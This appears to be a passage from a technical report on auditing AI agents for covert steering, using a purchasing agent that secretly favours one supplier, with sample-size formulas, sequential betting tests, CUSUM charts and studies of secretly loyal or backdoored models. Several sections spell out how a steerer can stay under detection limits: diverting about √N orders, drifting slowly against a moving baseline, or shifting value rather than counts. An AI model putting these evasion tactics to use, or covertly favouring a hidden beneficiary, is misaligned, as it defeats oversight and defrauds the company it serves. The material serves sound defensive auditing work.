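Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of orders. To detect a shift half as large, the auditor needs standard errors half as large, which takes four times as many orders.

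| A's share rises from 20% to | Orders needed, baseline known | Orders needed in each group, baseline estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 21.5% | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| 23% | 1,140 | 2,300 |
| 26% | 290 | 610 |
| 50% | 13 | 31 |

The last column is for an auditor who has to measure the baseline on a separate group of unsteered orders. Both rates are then uncertain, so each group has to be about twice as large and the whole audit about four times as large. Matched pairs avoid most of this increase. If 9% of pairs are discordant, as in the earlier example with A's name, about 620 pairs (1,240 runs) are enough to detect a 3-point difference, compared with 4,600 runs split between two separate groups.

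The number of orders needed also depends on the baseline. If a contract already gives A 60% of orders, detecting a rise to 63% takes about 1,630 orders, while detecting a rise from 1% to 4% takes only about 120. Stricter standards also require more orders. For the rise from 20% to 23%, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 95% would require about 2,900. Testing for a shift in either direction, at the original 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, would require about 1,440.

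The formula is least accurate for small samples. NIST recommends adding 1/d to the result, which raises the 13 orders in the last row to about 17. An exact calculation supports this correction, giving a power of only 71% for 13 orders and 83% for 17.

An auditor who doesn't trust the formula can measure the power by simulation. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for checking whether a model has an advantage on the published version of a test, plants an artificial advantage in its own data and counts how often the audit finds it. With 200 questions from a set of maths problems, the audit found a ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time but a five-point one only about half the time. The purchasing company could do the same by copying its records, switching randomly chosen orders from other suppliers to A until 3% of all orders have been moved, and running its test on the altered copies.

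### When the steering acts on few decisions

Steering with a trigger is much harder to detect in the overall average. Suppose the agent gives A 50% instead of 20% of the orders for one city, which receives 5% of all orders. This 30-point shift raises A's overall share by just 1.5 points, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs about 4,500 orders. An auditor who knows it can test only that city's orders and needs about 13, or 17 with the correction.

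The saving is still large if the auditor has to wait for real orders instead of staging them, because about 340 orders will include 17 for that city. An auditor who knows only that the trigger lies in a region that receives a fifth of all orders also needs fewer orders. The shift within that region is 7.5 points, so about 190 of its orders are enough, which means waiting for about 950 orders in total.

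When the auditor measures only the overall share, the required number of orders grows as 1/(f × d)², so halving either the active fraction f or the shift d quadruples it. When the auditor knows the trigger, the required number of relevant orders depends only on d, and the time needed to collect them grows as 1/f.

### Testing many possible beneficiaries

So far the auditor has suspected A. An auditor with no suspect might test 100 possible beneficiaries, such as parent companies, home countries and other groupings of suppliers, each normally receiving about a fifth of orders. The auditor can use the same orders for all 100 tests because the groupings overlap. But if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an unsteered agent would set off about five alarms.

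The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing the false-alarm rate by the number of tests, and it works whether or not the tests are independent. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and its alarm line moves from 1.645 to 3.29 standard errors above the baseline. If the auditor still used 1,140 orders, the power to detect a 3-point shift would fall from 80% to about 24%, and restoring it would take about 3,100 orders.

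That is less than three times the original number, for 100 times as many candidates. Each further tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 1,000 orders, so checking 1,000 candidates takes about 4,100 orders and checking 10,000 takes about 5,000. A company that already has the orders can therefore check a long list of possible beneficiaries.

Testing many triggers takes more orders because each trigger usually needs its own. Checking 100 cities for the 30-point shift takes about 41 orders per city by an exact calculation, or 4,100 in all. That is almost as many as the 4,500 needed to detect the shift in the overall average, but the city-by-city test would also identify the trigger.

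CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 used 250 runs per configuration. By the same arithmetic, if the runs were independent, detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% after correcting for 120 comparisons would take about 920 per configuration.

### When steered outputs carry a distinctive mark

An audit needs fewer decisions to detect rare steering if the steered outputs contain something that an unsteered agent almost never produces. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) calculates how many fewer for a different problem, called model substitution. Its method, IRIS, audits gateways, which are services that pass customers' requests on to AI models. A gateway might secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. As with rare steering, the auditor is looking for a change in a fraction f of the outputs.

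IRIS asks the gateway for random numbers or strings, which different models produce with different biases. It then scores how unusual each answer would be for the advertised model and counts an answer above a set threshold as a "tell". Let q be the share of the cheaper model's answers that are tells. If the advertised model almost never produces one, the auditor can raise an alarm at the first tell. The chance of seeing none in m answers is (1 − f × q)^m, which is at most e^(−fqm). To keep the chance of a miss below δ, it is enough to collect

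m = ln(1/δ) / (f × q)

answers. Under the paper's Theorem 1, the cost therefore grows as 1/f when there is a distinctive mark. When there isn't one, the auditor has to compare how often each kind of answer appears, and for small differences the cost grows as

m ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² / (f² × χ²),

where χ² measures how much the two models' outputs differ. The numerator uses the same 5% and 80% as before.

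The second formula applies to the purchasing agent because an unsteered agent also sends a fifth of its orders to A. For a choice between A and everyone else, χ² is d²/(p0(1 − p0)). With the 30-point shift, that is 0.09/0.16, or about 0.56. When f is 5%, the formula gives about 4,400 orders. This is close to the earlier 4,500 because both formulas measure the shift against the same kind of random variation.

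The first formula would fit an agent that almost never makes the favoured choice without steering, as in Li and colleagues' software-package test. Making that choice even once would then be almost enough to reveal steering. An unusual phrase in the agent's explanation could be similarly strong evidence, as could a pattern in its activations, if a probe can distinguish it from normal activity.

Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 commercial and open models. The table compares their results with the formula for supplier A.

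| Share of outputs affected (f) | IRIS: answers needed to detect substitution | Supplier A: orders needed to detect a 30-point shift in the affected orders |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 77 |
| 20% | 16 | 290 |
| 10% | 32 | 1,140 |
| 5% | 64 | 4,500 |

Each time f halves, the IRIS figure doubles and the figure for A roughly quadruples. The two columns use different standards of success, so only their rates of growth are comparable. Each IRIS figure is the median, over pairs of models, of the number of answers needed to rank a dishonest gateway above an honest one 95% of the time.

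Those figures also leave out the answers needed to establish that a mark is rare. With 1,000 answers from the genuine model, an auditor can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5% only for audits of up to 16 answers, even if none of the 1,000 contains the mark. With 10,000, the limit is 166. For their full-scale test, Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed the genuine model to produce some marks and compared rates, which requires a number of answers proportional to 1/f². With 80 answers, this test detected substitution 85% of the time when it affected 30% of requests. Detection fell to 30% when substitution affected 10% of requests, and to 11% when it affected 5%. These results cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that differed enough for the test to be usable.

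Slight steering would probably be harder to find, because a steered agent may differ from its unsteered version less than any two of these models differ from each other. A closer comparison may be two copies of the same model set to slightly different temperatures. In that comparison, 256 answers were not enough to detect the change reliably at any fraction.

In one check in IRIS, Zhang and colleagues chose the number of answers intended to give 90% power, but the actual power averaged 73%, and only 18% of pairs reached 90%. They had estimated each pair's rates from only about 33 answers. If the purchasing company plans its audit from a few dozen old orders, it should expect similar errors and add a generous margin to the number of decisions it audits.

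### Decisions that are not independent

Every number so far is correct only if the decisions are independent. An agent that reads the same catalogue page or saved note for 20 orders may make the same choice in all of them, and those orders then provide little more evidence than one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect in standard tests of language models. In one reading test, many questions share a passage, and accounting for those groups made the standard error 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 for a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test. The number of decisions needed grows with the square of this ratio, so a ratio of 3.05 raises the 1,140 orders to about 10,600.

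If orders come in batches of k, and the correlation between the agent's choices within a batch is r, the required number rises by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × r.

With batches of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the auditor needs about 3,300 orders. An auditor who ignores the batches will also get too many false alarms, because the overall share varies more than the formula assumes. The usual remedy is to calculate "clustered" standard errors, which treat the batch as the independent unit. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, makes this analysis easier. According to its documentation, a 2-point gap between two models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

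Miller also calculates how much repeated runs of the same question help. In one example, where questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right, asking 250 questions four times each gives an average with twice the variance of asking 1,000 questions once. If each run costs the same, the auditor should therefore prefer new orders to repeated runs of the same ones. Lowering the temperature can backfire. In another of the paper's examples, it makes uncertain answers always right or always wrong, which triples the part of the variance that repeated runs can't remove.

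### Choosing decisions that reveal more

With random sampling, many queries reveal little. An active audit chooses each query based on the answers so far. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces an active audit called BAFA, which tests whether a model ranks cases more accurately for one group of people than for another.

BAFA starts with a small, balanced set of queries. It then trains two small stand-in models that both roughly reproduce the answers so far. In one, the gap between the groups is as large as those answers allow, and in the other it is as small as they allow. The true gap should lie between these two values. BAFA next queries the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, because those answers will narrow the range fastest, and repeats the process until the range is small enough.

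| System tested | Accuracy required | BAFA queries | Balanced random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with a bias the researchers had built in | within 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| The same detector | within 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, identifying occupations from biographies | within 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| The same model | within 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving ranges from 1.4-fold to 41-fold and shrinks when the auditor accepts a rougher answer. For GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA was less accurate than random sampling during the first 100 to 120 queries. Hartmann and colleagues also warn against treating BAFA's range as a guarantee when the stand-ins differ greatly from the audited model.

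The auditor would have to adapt BAFA to estimate the effect of A's name on a purchasing agent. BAFA needs a numerical score for each case, the right answers and a label for each group, but a choice between equally good suppliers has no right answer.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, measure something closer to a preference for A: the difference between groups in how often a model gives a certain answer. Their auditor learns only how the groups compare, without trying to copy the whole model. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of queries it needs grows no faster than one over the permitted error, compared with one over the error squared for simple random sampling. A version for owners who falsify some answers has a similar limit, with extra terms, if the chance of falsification stays below one half. But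 the proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same query. An agent that varies its choices would bring back some of the noise that makes small shifts take many queries to measure.

Saving queries is harder when nobody can recognise a steered decision. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes how to review as few AI decisions as possible while keeping the rate of uncorrected errors below a target. The method uses a confidence score to choose which decisions to review. It also assumes that each review reveals whether the decision was wrong, but a reviewer who looked at an order for A would find no error.

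The purchasing company can still use fewer queries by testing only the orders that A can win. Under the price rule described earlier, these make up 40% of orders, and steering that adds 3 percentage points to A's overall share raises its share of them from 50% to 57.5%. Detecting this increase takes about 270 of those orders, compared with 1,140 if the audit samples from all orders.

### How much steering can escape a full audit

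A company that records every order can audit all of them, but a steerer can still avoid detection by diverting few enough. With a known baseline of 20%, the formula simplifies to a detectable shift of about 1/√N, or about √N diverted orders out of N. This is 100 in 10,000 orders (1 percentage point) or 1,000 in a million (0.1 points). A steerer who diverts that many has a one-in-five chance of escaping detection. One who diverts about 15 orders in 10,000 would be flagged only 10% of the time, compared with 5% for an unsteered agent.

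Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) found the same pattern in covert communication. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, they studied a sender who hides a message in radio noise while a warden listens. They proved that to keep the warden doing little better than guessing, the sender can transmit only on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel. If the message length grows faster than this, then over enough uses the warden will almost certainly detect the message or the receiver won't be able to read it reliably.

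For a weak signal, the evidence in each observation grows with the square of the signal's strength, and evidence adds up over n observations. To keep the total evidence constant, the sender has to reduce the strength in proportion to 1/√n. The total amount sent then grows in proportion to n × 1/√n = √n. A steerer who diverts orders has to reduce the share diverted in the same way. An inequality in Bash and colleagues' proof limits the power of any test based on which orders went to A. If the steerer diverts 15 of 10,000 orders, no such test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the steering more than about 24% of the time.

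A similar law applies to steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary files. Steganography is closer to steering because the sender alters existing material. The sender can safely change about √n of a file's n symbols. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a file four times as large, which can hide only twice as much at the same risk of detection.

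These laws assume that the watcher knows the normal rate precisely and moves its alarm threshold closer to that rate as decisions accumulate. If the company instead investigates only when A's share exceeds 21%, however many orders it has, a steerer can add almost 1 percentage point to that share indefinitely. That is about 100 orders in 10,000, but 10,000 in a million. An imprecise baseline also lets the number of steered orders grow in proportion to the total. If the company estimated its baseline from 1,140 clean orders, the smallest shift it can reliably detect stays near 3 points however many live orders it collects, and 3 points of a million orders is 30,000.

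*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) describes how this uncertainty can arise and persist. A warden who can observe quiet periods can learn the normal noise level from them, and the square-root limit returns. But if another transmitter keeps changing the noise level at random, past quiet periods don't reveal the current level, and the sender can hide an amount that grows in proportion to n. Price changes and new product lines could help a steerer in the same way by moving A's legitimate share from month to month. The company can protect itself by measuring the baseline at the same time as the steered rate, for example by hiding the suppliers' names in a random half of its current orders.

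A steerer can also exploit what the company doesn't record. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) shows that a sender can escape the square-root limit if some mixture of signals looks exactly like silence to the warden. This is easier when the sender has many signals and the warden can distinguish only a few outcomes. Suppose half of the company's orders are large and half are small, and a large order is worth ten times as much. If steering raises A's share of the large orders from 20% to 25% and lowers its share of the small ones from 20% to 15%, A still gets 20% of all orders. No test of A's order count can detect this, but A's share of the spending rises from 20% to about 24%, so the auditor should measure spending as well as counts.

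Dividing the orders into separate audits also lets more steering through. With 10,000 orders a month, a steerer can divert about 100 each month, or 1,200 a year, with the same risk of detection in each monthly audit. A single test of the year's 120,000 orders would be as likely to detect about 350 diverted orders as a monthly audit is to detect 100. But a company that waits until the end of the year to test could lose the diverted orders before it notices. One that repeats the ordinary test on its growing total every month will raise too many false alarms unless it uses a sequential test.

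## Watching a running agent without too many false alarms

A company has to check a running agent repeatedly, because steering can begin at any time through a new note in memory, a changed catalogue page or a model update. But an ordinary test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the company runs it once, on a number of orders chosen in advance.

### What repeated testing does to the false-alarm rate

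An unsteered agent's share for supplier A varies around 20%, so a company that tests every day will raise a false alarm if chance moves the share far enough on any one day. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of two groups that did not differ, testing each study 100 times as the data came in. In 37.6% of the studies, at least one test crossed the usual 5% threshold. A company testing daily would run 100 tests in just over three months. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes, in a discussion of A/B tests, that the false alarm rate can reach 100% with unlimited data.

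Repeated testing can cause false alarms even when each test covers only the most recent results. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined a common way of monitoring AI products, which repeats a test on a rolling window after every new score. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a test designed for repeated checks.

The company could divide its 5% by the number of planned looks, as it would for a long list of suspects, but then it has to decide in advance when monitoring will end. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also points out that the data alone may not reveal the problem afterwards, so anyone judging an audit should ask how often the auditor looked and what would have made them stop.

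### Testing by betting

A sequential test keeps its false-alarm rate no matter how often the company checks the results. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes such tests as betting games. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each order that the agent is steered. The odds are fair for an unsteered agent, so the gambler can expect no profit if the agent is unsteered. If the wealth grows large anyway, those odds are probably wrong for this agent.

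When the shift is known, the best bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by the likelihood ratio calculated earlier for a single order, which is 1.15 when the agent picks A and 0.9625 when it picks anyone else. For an unsteered agent, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.15 + 0.8 × 0.9625 = 1, so the bet is fair.

The company raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ville's inequality, from 1939, guarantees that for an unsteered agent

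P(wealth ever reaches 1/alpha) ≤ alpha.

To see why, suppose many gamblers each start with 1, bet on unsteered agents, and stop if they reach 20. The bets are fair, so the gamblers' average wealth stays at 1. At most 5% of them can reach 20, because if more did, their money alone would put the average above 1. This argument doesn't depend on when anyone checks, so the company can check after every order for as long as it likes.

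Suppose a steered agent gives A 23% of its orders. After 1,000 orders, with 230 for A, the wealth is 1.15²³⁰ × 0.9625⁷⁷⁰, or about 15. After 1,200 orders, with 276 for A, it is about 26, which is past the alarm line of 20. The logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

0.23 × ln 1.15 + 0.77 × ln 0.9625 ≈ 0.0027

per order. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm takes about 1,100 orders on average. An unsteered agent that gives A 200 of its first 1,000 orders leaves the gambler with only 0.07.

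Because the betting test can be checked at any time, it needs stronger evidence to raise the alarm. A company that had planned a single test at 1,000 orders would have raised the alarm at 222 orders for A, while the betting test still hasn't raised it at 230. The betting test needs roughly 1,600 orders for an 80% chance of catching this shift, compared with 1,140 for a single test of fixed size. But half the time, the betting test raises the alarm within about 850 orders.

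The guarantee also depends on the assumed odds being right. If an unsteered agent would give A 21% of orders, the chance of a false alarm at some point rises from 5% to about 38%. Orders that share a web page or a saved note can also cause false alarms, because the agent's earlier choices then help predict its next one. The company should treat such a batch as a single bet. An alarm shows only that the choices no longer fit the assumed baseline, and finding the cause takes a separate investigation.

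Each bet is designed for a certain size of shift. With these multipliers, the wealth tends to grow only if A's share is above about 21.5%, so the test will usually miss a shift of less than 1.5 points. A company that doesn't know what size to expect can divide the starting wealth among several bets and add up the results, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. If it splits the wealth equally among five bets, including the one for 23%, that bet may have to bring the total to the alarm line on its own, which would take about 1,700 orders instead of 1,100.

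### A shift that starts midway

The gambler loses money while the agent is unsteered. After 10,000 unsteered orders, the gambler's wealth has typically fallen to about four trillionths. If steering began then, the gambler would need about 10,800 more orders to recover the losses and reach 20.

A CUSUM chart, a method from the 1950s, solves this problem by never letting the wealth restart below 1. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give the rule as

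new wealth = multiplier × max(old wealth, 1).

In effect, a new gambler starts betting at every order, and the chart tracks the wealth of the richest one. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure tracks the gamblers' total wealth.

Because the chart keeps restarting, it will eventually raise a false alarm on any agent. Users therefore set the average number of orders before a false alarm, called the average run length, instead of capping the chance of ever having a false alarm at 5%. The table gives approximate figures for the purchasing agent, assuming a known baseline and independent orders.

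| Alarm line | Average orders before a false alarm | Average orders to detect a 3-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,600 | 800 |
| 30 | 10,500 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 4 million | 3,000 |

Shin and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least as large as the alarm line, even when the orders are not independent, provided the bets are fair. Relying on that guarantee slows detection here. A company that wants an average of at least 10,000 orders between false alarms would set the line at 10,000 and wait about 3,000 orders to detect the shift. If it trusts its model of the agent, it can get the same average with a line of 30 and detect the shift in about 900 orders.

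An average can also hide early false alarms. A useless rule that raises an alarm on the first order half the time, and otherwise waits until order 20,000, has an average run length of about 10,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that charts built from fair bets can't behave like this, because their chance of a false alarm within t orders is at most t divided by the alarm line. A company that places 10,000 orders a year and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm within a year can set the line at 200,000. The chart would then take about 4,200 orders to detect the shift, no matter when the steering began.

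Simple betting sometimes does better than a CUSUM-type chart. Li compared a betting test with Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, on changes in an AI grader, and both kept false alarms under control. When an update made the grader slightly more lenient, the betting test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on another, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley. However, the change came a quarter of the way through a short stream, so the betting test had little time to lose money beforehand. Li's test also limits its losses by adjusting its bets to past results and betting little while nothing seems to have changed.

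### The behavioural-shift test

The purchasing company knows what to count, but a shift in written answers can take many forms. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, present a betting test that learns what to bet on. It compares the current version of a model with an earlier one:

1. Both versions answer the same prompt.
2. A scoring function gives each answer a behaviour score from 0 to 1. For toxicity, the score estimates the share of readers who would find the text toxic.
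3. A small neural network, trained only on scores from earlier prompts, gives each score a value φ between −1/2 and 1/2. The test then multiplies the wealth by (1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)) / e^ε.
4. If the wealth has reached 1/alpha, the test stops and reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on all the scores so far, and the test moves on to the next prompt.

If the two versions behave alike, the φ values cancel on average and the bet is fair. The tolerance ε reduces the wealth on every prompt, by about 1% when ε = 0.01, so the network has to find a difference large enough to make up for that loss.

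For the toxicity tests, Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least-changed versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more. Its false-alarm rate on unaltered models stayed below 5%, although each rate comes from only 24 runs.

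The test also detected unintended changes. When the researchers trained Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, its average toxicity rose. One of the five resulting models, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version trained to refuse less. With a strict tolerance and 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five models in every run.

For translation, Richter and colleagues used BLEU, a score of how closely a translation matches a reference. Llama 3 scored 0.168 with a simple prompt and 0.177 with worked examples in the prompt. They set the tolerance to the distance between these two conditions and compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the difference in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

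These results all depend on a score that measures the behaviour that changed. A toxicity score won't move when a purchasing agent starts to favour A, however many prompts the test uses. Richter and colleagues say their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which general prompts may never trigger. A score only loosely related to the behaviour can still be useful, but it may also react to other changes.

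*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a monitor that compares new outputs with a saved set of clean ones, so it doesn't need the old model. The monitor also keeps updating its estimate of what has changed, and in one version a language model writes descriptions of possible changes. On three real datasets, including one from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than monitors with a fixed measure at the same false-alarm level.

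In those tests, as few as 30 clean examples were enough to control false alarms, but detecting a 3-point shift would take many more. If the purchasing company saved 30 clean orders and 5 happened to be for A, its baseline would be 16.7%, and an unsteered agent would appear to favour A by more than 3 points. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) accounts for this risk by setting a separate limit on the chance that the reference data are misleading.

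### How much change to tolerate

A tolerance stops the test from reporting harmless changes, but it can also hide harmful ones. Richter and colleagues repeated the translation test with larger models. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3 70B's BLEU score from 0.079 to 0.121, and they again used this difference to set the tolerance. The larger Aya model scored 0.123, more than 50% higher than Llama 3 with the simple prompt, but the test found no difference in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The worked examples had such a large effect that the tolerance based on it also covered the difference between the models.

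Subtracting the tolerance at every prompt also makes the test bad at detecting small shifts in a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the score is 1 when the agent picks A and 0 otherwise, the old version picks A in 20% of orders and the new one in 23%, and their choices are independent. Even the best bet on these scores increases the logarithm of the wealth by only 0.0013 per order, so with a tolerance of 0.01 subtracted each time, the wealth shrinks. It would shrink for any shift below about 9 points, although a tolerance of 0.01 seems to allow a shift of only about 1 point. Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually catches every change beyond the tolerance, but only if the learned bet can increase the logarithm of the wealth by more than the tolerance subtracts, which no bet can do in this example.

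Building the tolerance into the odds works better. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) does this by subtracting the tolerated change from each result before betting. To tolerate 1 point, the purchasing company would bet against a share of 21% instead of 20%, with multipliers of 0.23 / 0.21 for A and 0.77 / 0.79 for anyone else. An agent at or below 21% then has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm. A 3-point shift would take about 2,500 orders to detect on average, compared with 1,100 without the tolerance.

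The tolerance should cover at least the uncertainty in the baseline. A baseline estimated from 1,600 clean orders has a standard error of 1 percentage point, so a company with that much data and no tolerance would be likely to flag agents that nobody is steering. How much larger to make the tolerance depends on how much loss the company can accept, because a careful steerer can stay just inside any tolerance indefinitely.

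### Steering that comes and goes

A single test on all orders can miss steering that affects only some of them. Suppose the earlier agent, which gives A 50% of the orders for one city, handles 20 cities with equal numbers of orders. A's overall share is then 21.5%, the point at which the original bet stops growing, so the test may run for years without an alarm.

The company can instead run a separate bet for each city, with multipliers of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for A and 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for anyone else. Because there are 20 bets, it raises the alarm line from 20 to 400. On average, the bet on the steered city reaches 400 after about 27 of that city's orders, or about 540 orders in total.

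Li found the same effect in tests on scored answers. When quality fell slightly in only one topic, in a way that a cheap grader couldn't detect, a test that pooled all topics never detected the fall, however many answers the better grader checked. Separate tests for each topic detected it with the same amount of checking.

These separate bets work only if the company divides its orders by something related to the trigger. If it can stage test orders, it can also adjust the search as it goes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an auditor choose each test case based on earlier results while still controlling false alarms. The audits look for a group of cases in which a system performs below a set standard, and they sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Passing such an audit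 is weaker evidence than failing one, because the auditor may have searched in the wrong places.

Steering can also switch on and off. If the agent favours A for 300 orders and then behaves normally for 300, the simple gambler loses in each normal period about as much as it won in the steered period before. A CUSUM chart limits those losses, but it typically needs a steered period of about 800 orders to reach even the lowest line in the table. If the company suspects a schedule, such as the last week of each quarter, it can run a separate bet on those weeks.

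### Seasons, updates and a moving baseline

A's legitimate share may change with the seasons. Suppose A sells heating equipment and normally gets 24% of orders in winter and 16% in summer. A test with a fixed baseline of 20% would flag an unsteered agent after about 670 winter orders. In summer, steering could raise A's share to 19% and the test would still not flag the agent.

The odds can change from order to order, as long as the company sets them before the agent chooses. It could bet against 24% in winter and 16% in summer, but this assumes that last year's pattern still holds. The company can avoid that assumption with matched pairs, running each live order a second time with neutral labels in place of the suppliers' names, without placing the second order. As in McNemar's test, it uses only the pairs in which the two choices differ, and it bets at even odds on which way the choice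 changed.

In the earlier example, each 1,000 pairs produced 60 flips toward A and 30 away. Multiplying the wealth by 4/3 for each flip toward A and by 2/3 for each flip away would raise the alarm after about 590 pairs on average. That is about 1,180 runs, close to the 1,100 orders the simple test needs with a perfectly known baseline. The season also affects both halves of each pair equally.

Model updates need similar care because providers don't always announce them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried commercial models every hour and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model a customer receives may no longer be the one described in the compliance documents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces a cheap way to check for changes, which needs only the model's text output and costs a thirtieth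 as much as the next best method of that kind. Such checks can show that a model has changed but not whether it now favours anyone.

If the company measures a new baseline from the first month of orders after an update, any steering that arrived with the update becomes part of that baseline, and later comparisons with it won't detect the steering. The company should keep a fixed set of saved orders, run them on both the old and new versions, and compare the two results for each order. If the old version is no longer available, the company can use its stored answers.

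If the company uses a language model to grade its agent's work, that grader may change too. Li tested having the current grader regularly regrade a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Changes in the agent can't affect these items, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. With 200 items, and one regraded after every fifth live item, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs of a simulated change on one dataset. With 50 items regraded a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed the change to the monitored system in 48 of 60 runs.

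A baseline that updates itself can absorb steering even without a model update. Suppose the company compares each month with the average of the previous three, and steering raises A's share from 20% to 23% overnight. The measured shift is 3 points in the first month, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and zero after that. A patient steerer can make the change harder to detect by adding a quarter of a point each month for a year. A's share still reaches 23%, but no month is more than half a point above its baseline. Detecting a half-point shift takes about 40,000 orders, even with a known baseline.

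*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also uses a moving baseline. It compares the latest 24 hourly samples with the previous 24, which suits its purpose of finding when a provider replaces a model. To catch slow steering, the company needs a frozen baseline from a period it has reason to trust, and should change it only for a documented reason, such as a price cut by A. This baseline will become less accurate as the market changes, so the company should also keep running the paired comparison on current orders.

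## Searching for an unknown trigger or beneficiary

All of these tests count something, such as orders for supplier A, so the auditor needs a suspected beneficiary before running them. An auditor who has just received an agent may not know whom it favours or under what conditions, and has to search for both. Most research on this problem concerns secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve a particular actor.

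*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a forum post, sorts these loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects what the model does. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own way of helping the beneficiary, instead of doing one thing that its trainer fixed in advance. The purchasing agent could fall anywhere in this space:

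| | Action fixed in advance | Agent chooses how to help |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow activation | Picks A for orders to one city | For orders to one city, helps A however it can, for example by overstating a rival's delivery time |
| Broad activation | Leans toward A in every order | Looks for chances to help A in every task, including ones that involve no order |

Existing research covers only part of this space, and the post's author worries most about loyalties that are broad in either dimension. Slight steering, such as the 3-point shift toward A, usually combines broad activation with a fixed action.

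*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that someone who plants an ordinary backdoor specifies both the trigger and the behaviour, which creates a shortcut between the two that a search can exploit. Someone who plants a broad loyalty specifies only a goal and leaves the model to decide when to act, so there may be no fixed trigger to find. But there are far fewer plausible beneficiaries, such as states, companies and powerful people, than possible triggers. An auditor can therefore list the beneficiaries and test each one, although each test needs many scenarios.

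The purchasing company has fewer possible beneficiaries to check than most, because whoever gains from a steered choice of supplier is probably one of the suppliers or someone who profits from them. Adding candidates to the search requires relatively few extra orders.

### Asking the model

The easiest way to search is to ask the model whom it serves. Lamerton and Roger tested this and several less direct methods on the loyal models they built from Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, at sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

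Each model trained on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, a user with extreme views wanted to act in a way that would help a certain politician, and the model encouraged it. In the rest, the extreme intent was missing or favoured a different politician, and the model refused. On 200 new conversations that combined extreme intent with the chosen politician, the trained loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0%, from the smallest model to the largest. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme intent and 1% of those about another politician.

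The training also penalised any change in how the models handled ordinary chat. Lamerton and Roger measured the remaining change as a divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to each possible next token. It stayed below 0.006 nats per token. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth in a betting test is also measured in nats, so the divergence can be converted into the amount of text needed to tell the models apart. At the 7-billion-parameter model's 0.0043 nats per token, someone who could read both models' probabilities would need about 700 tokens, or a page of text, to reach odds of 20 to 1 about which model wrote it. That would only show that someone had retrained the model, which is also true after a harmless update.

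The auditor in these experiments could send prompts and read answers but could not look inside the model. Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts for each of five methods and ran each prompt three times, for 30 attempts per method:

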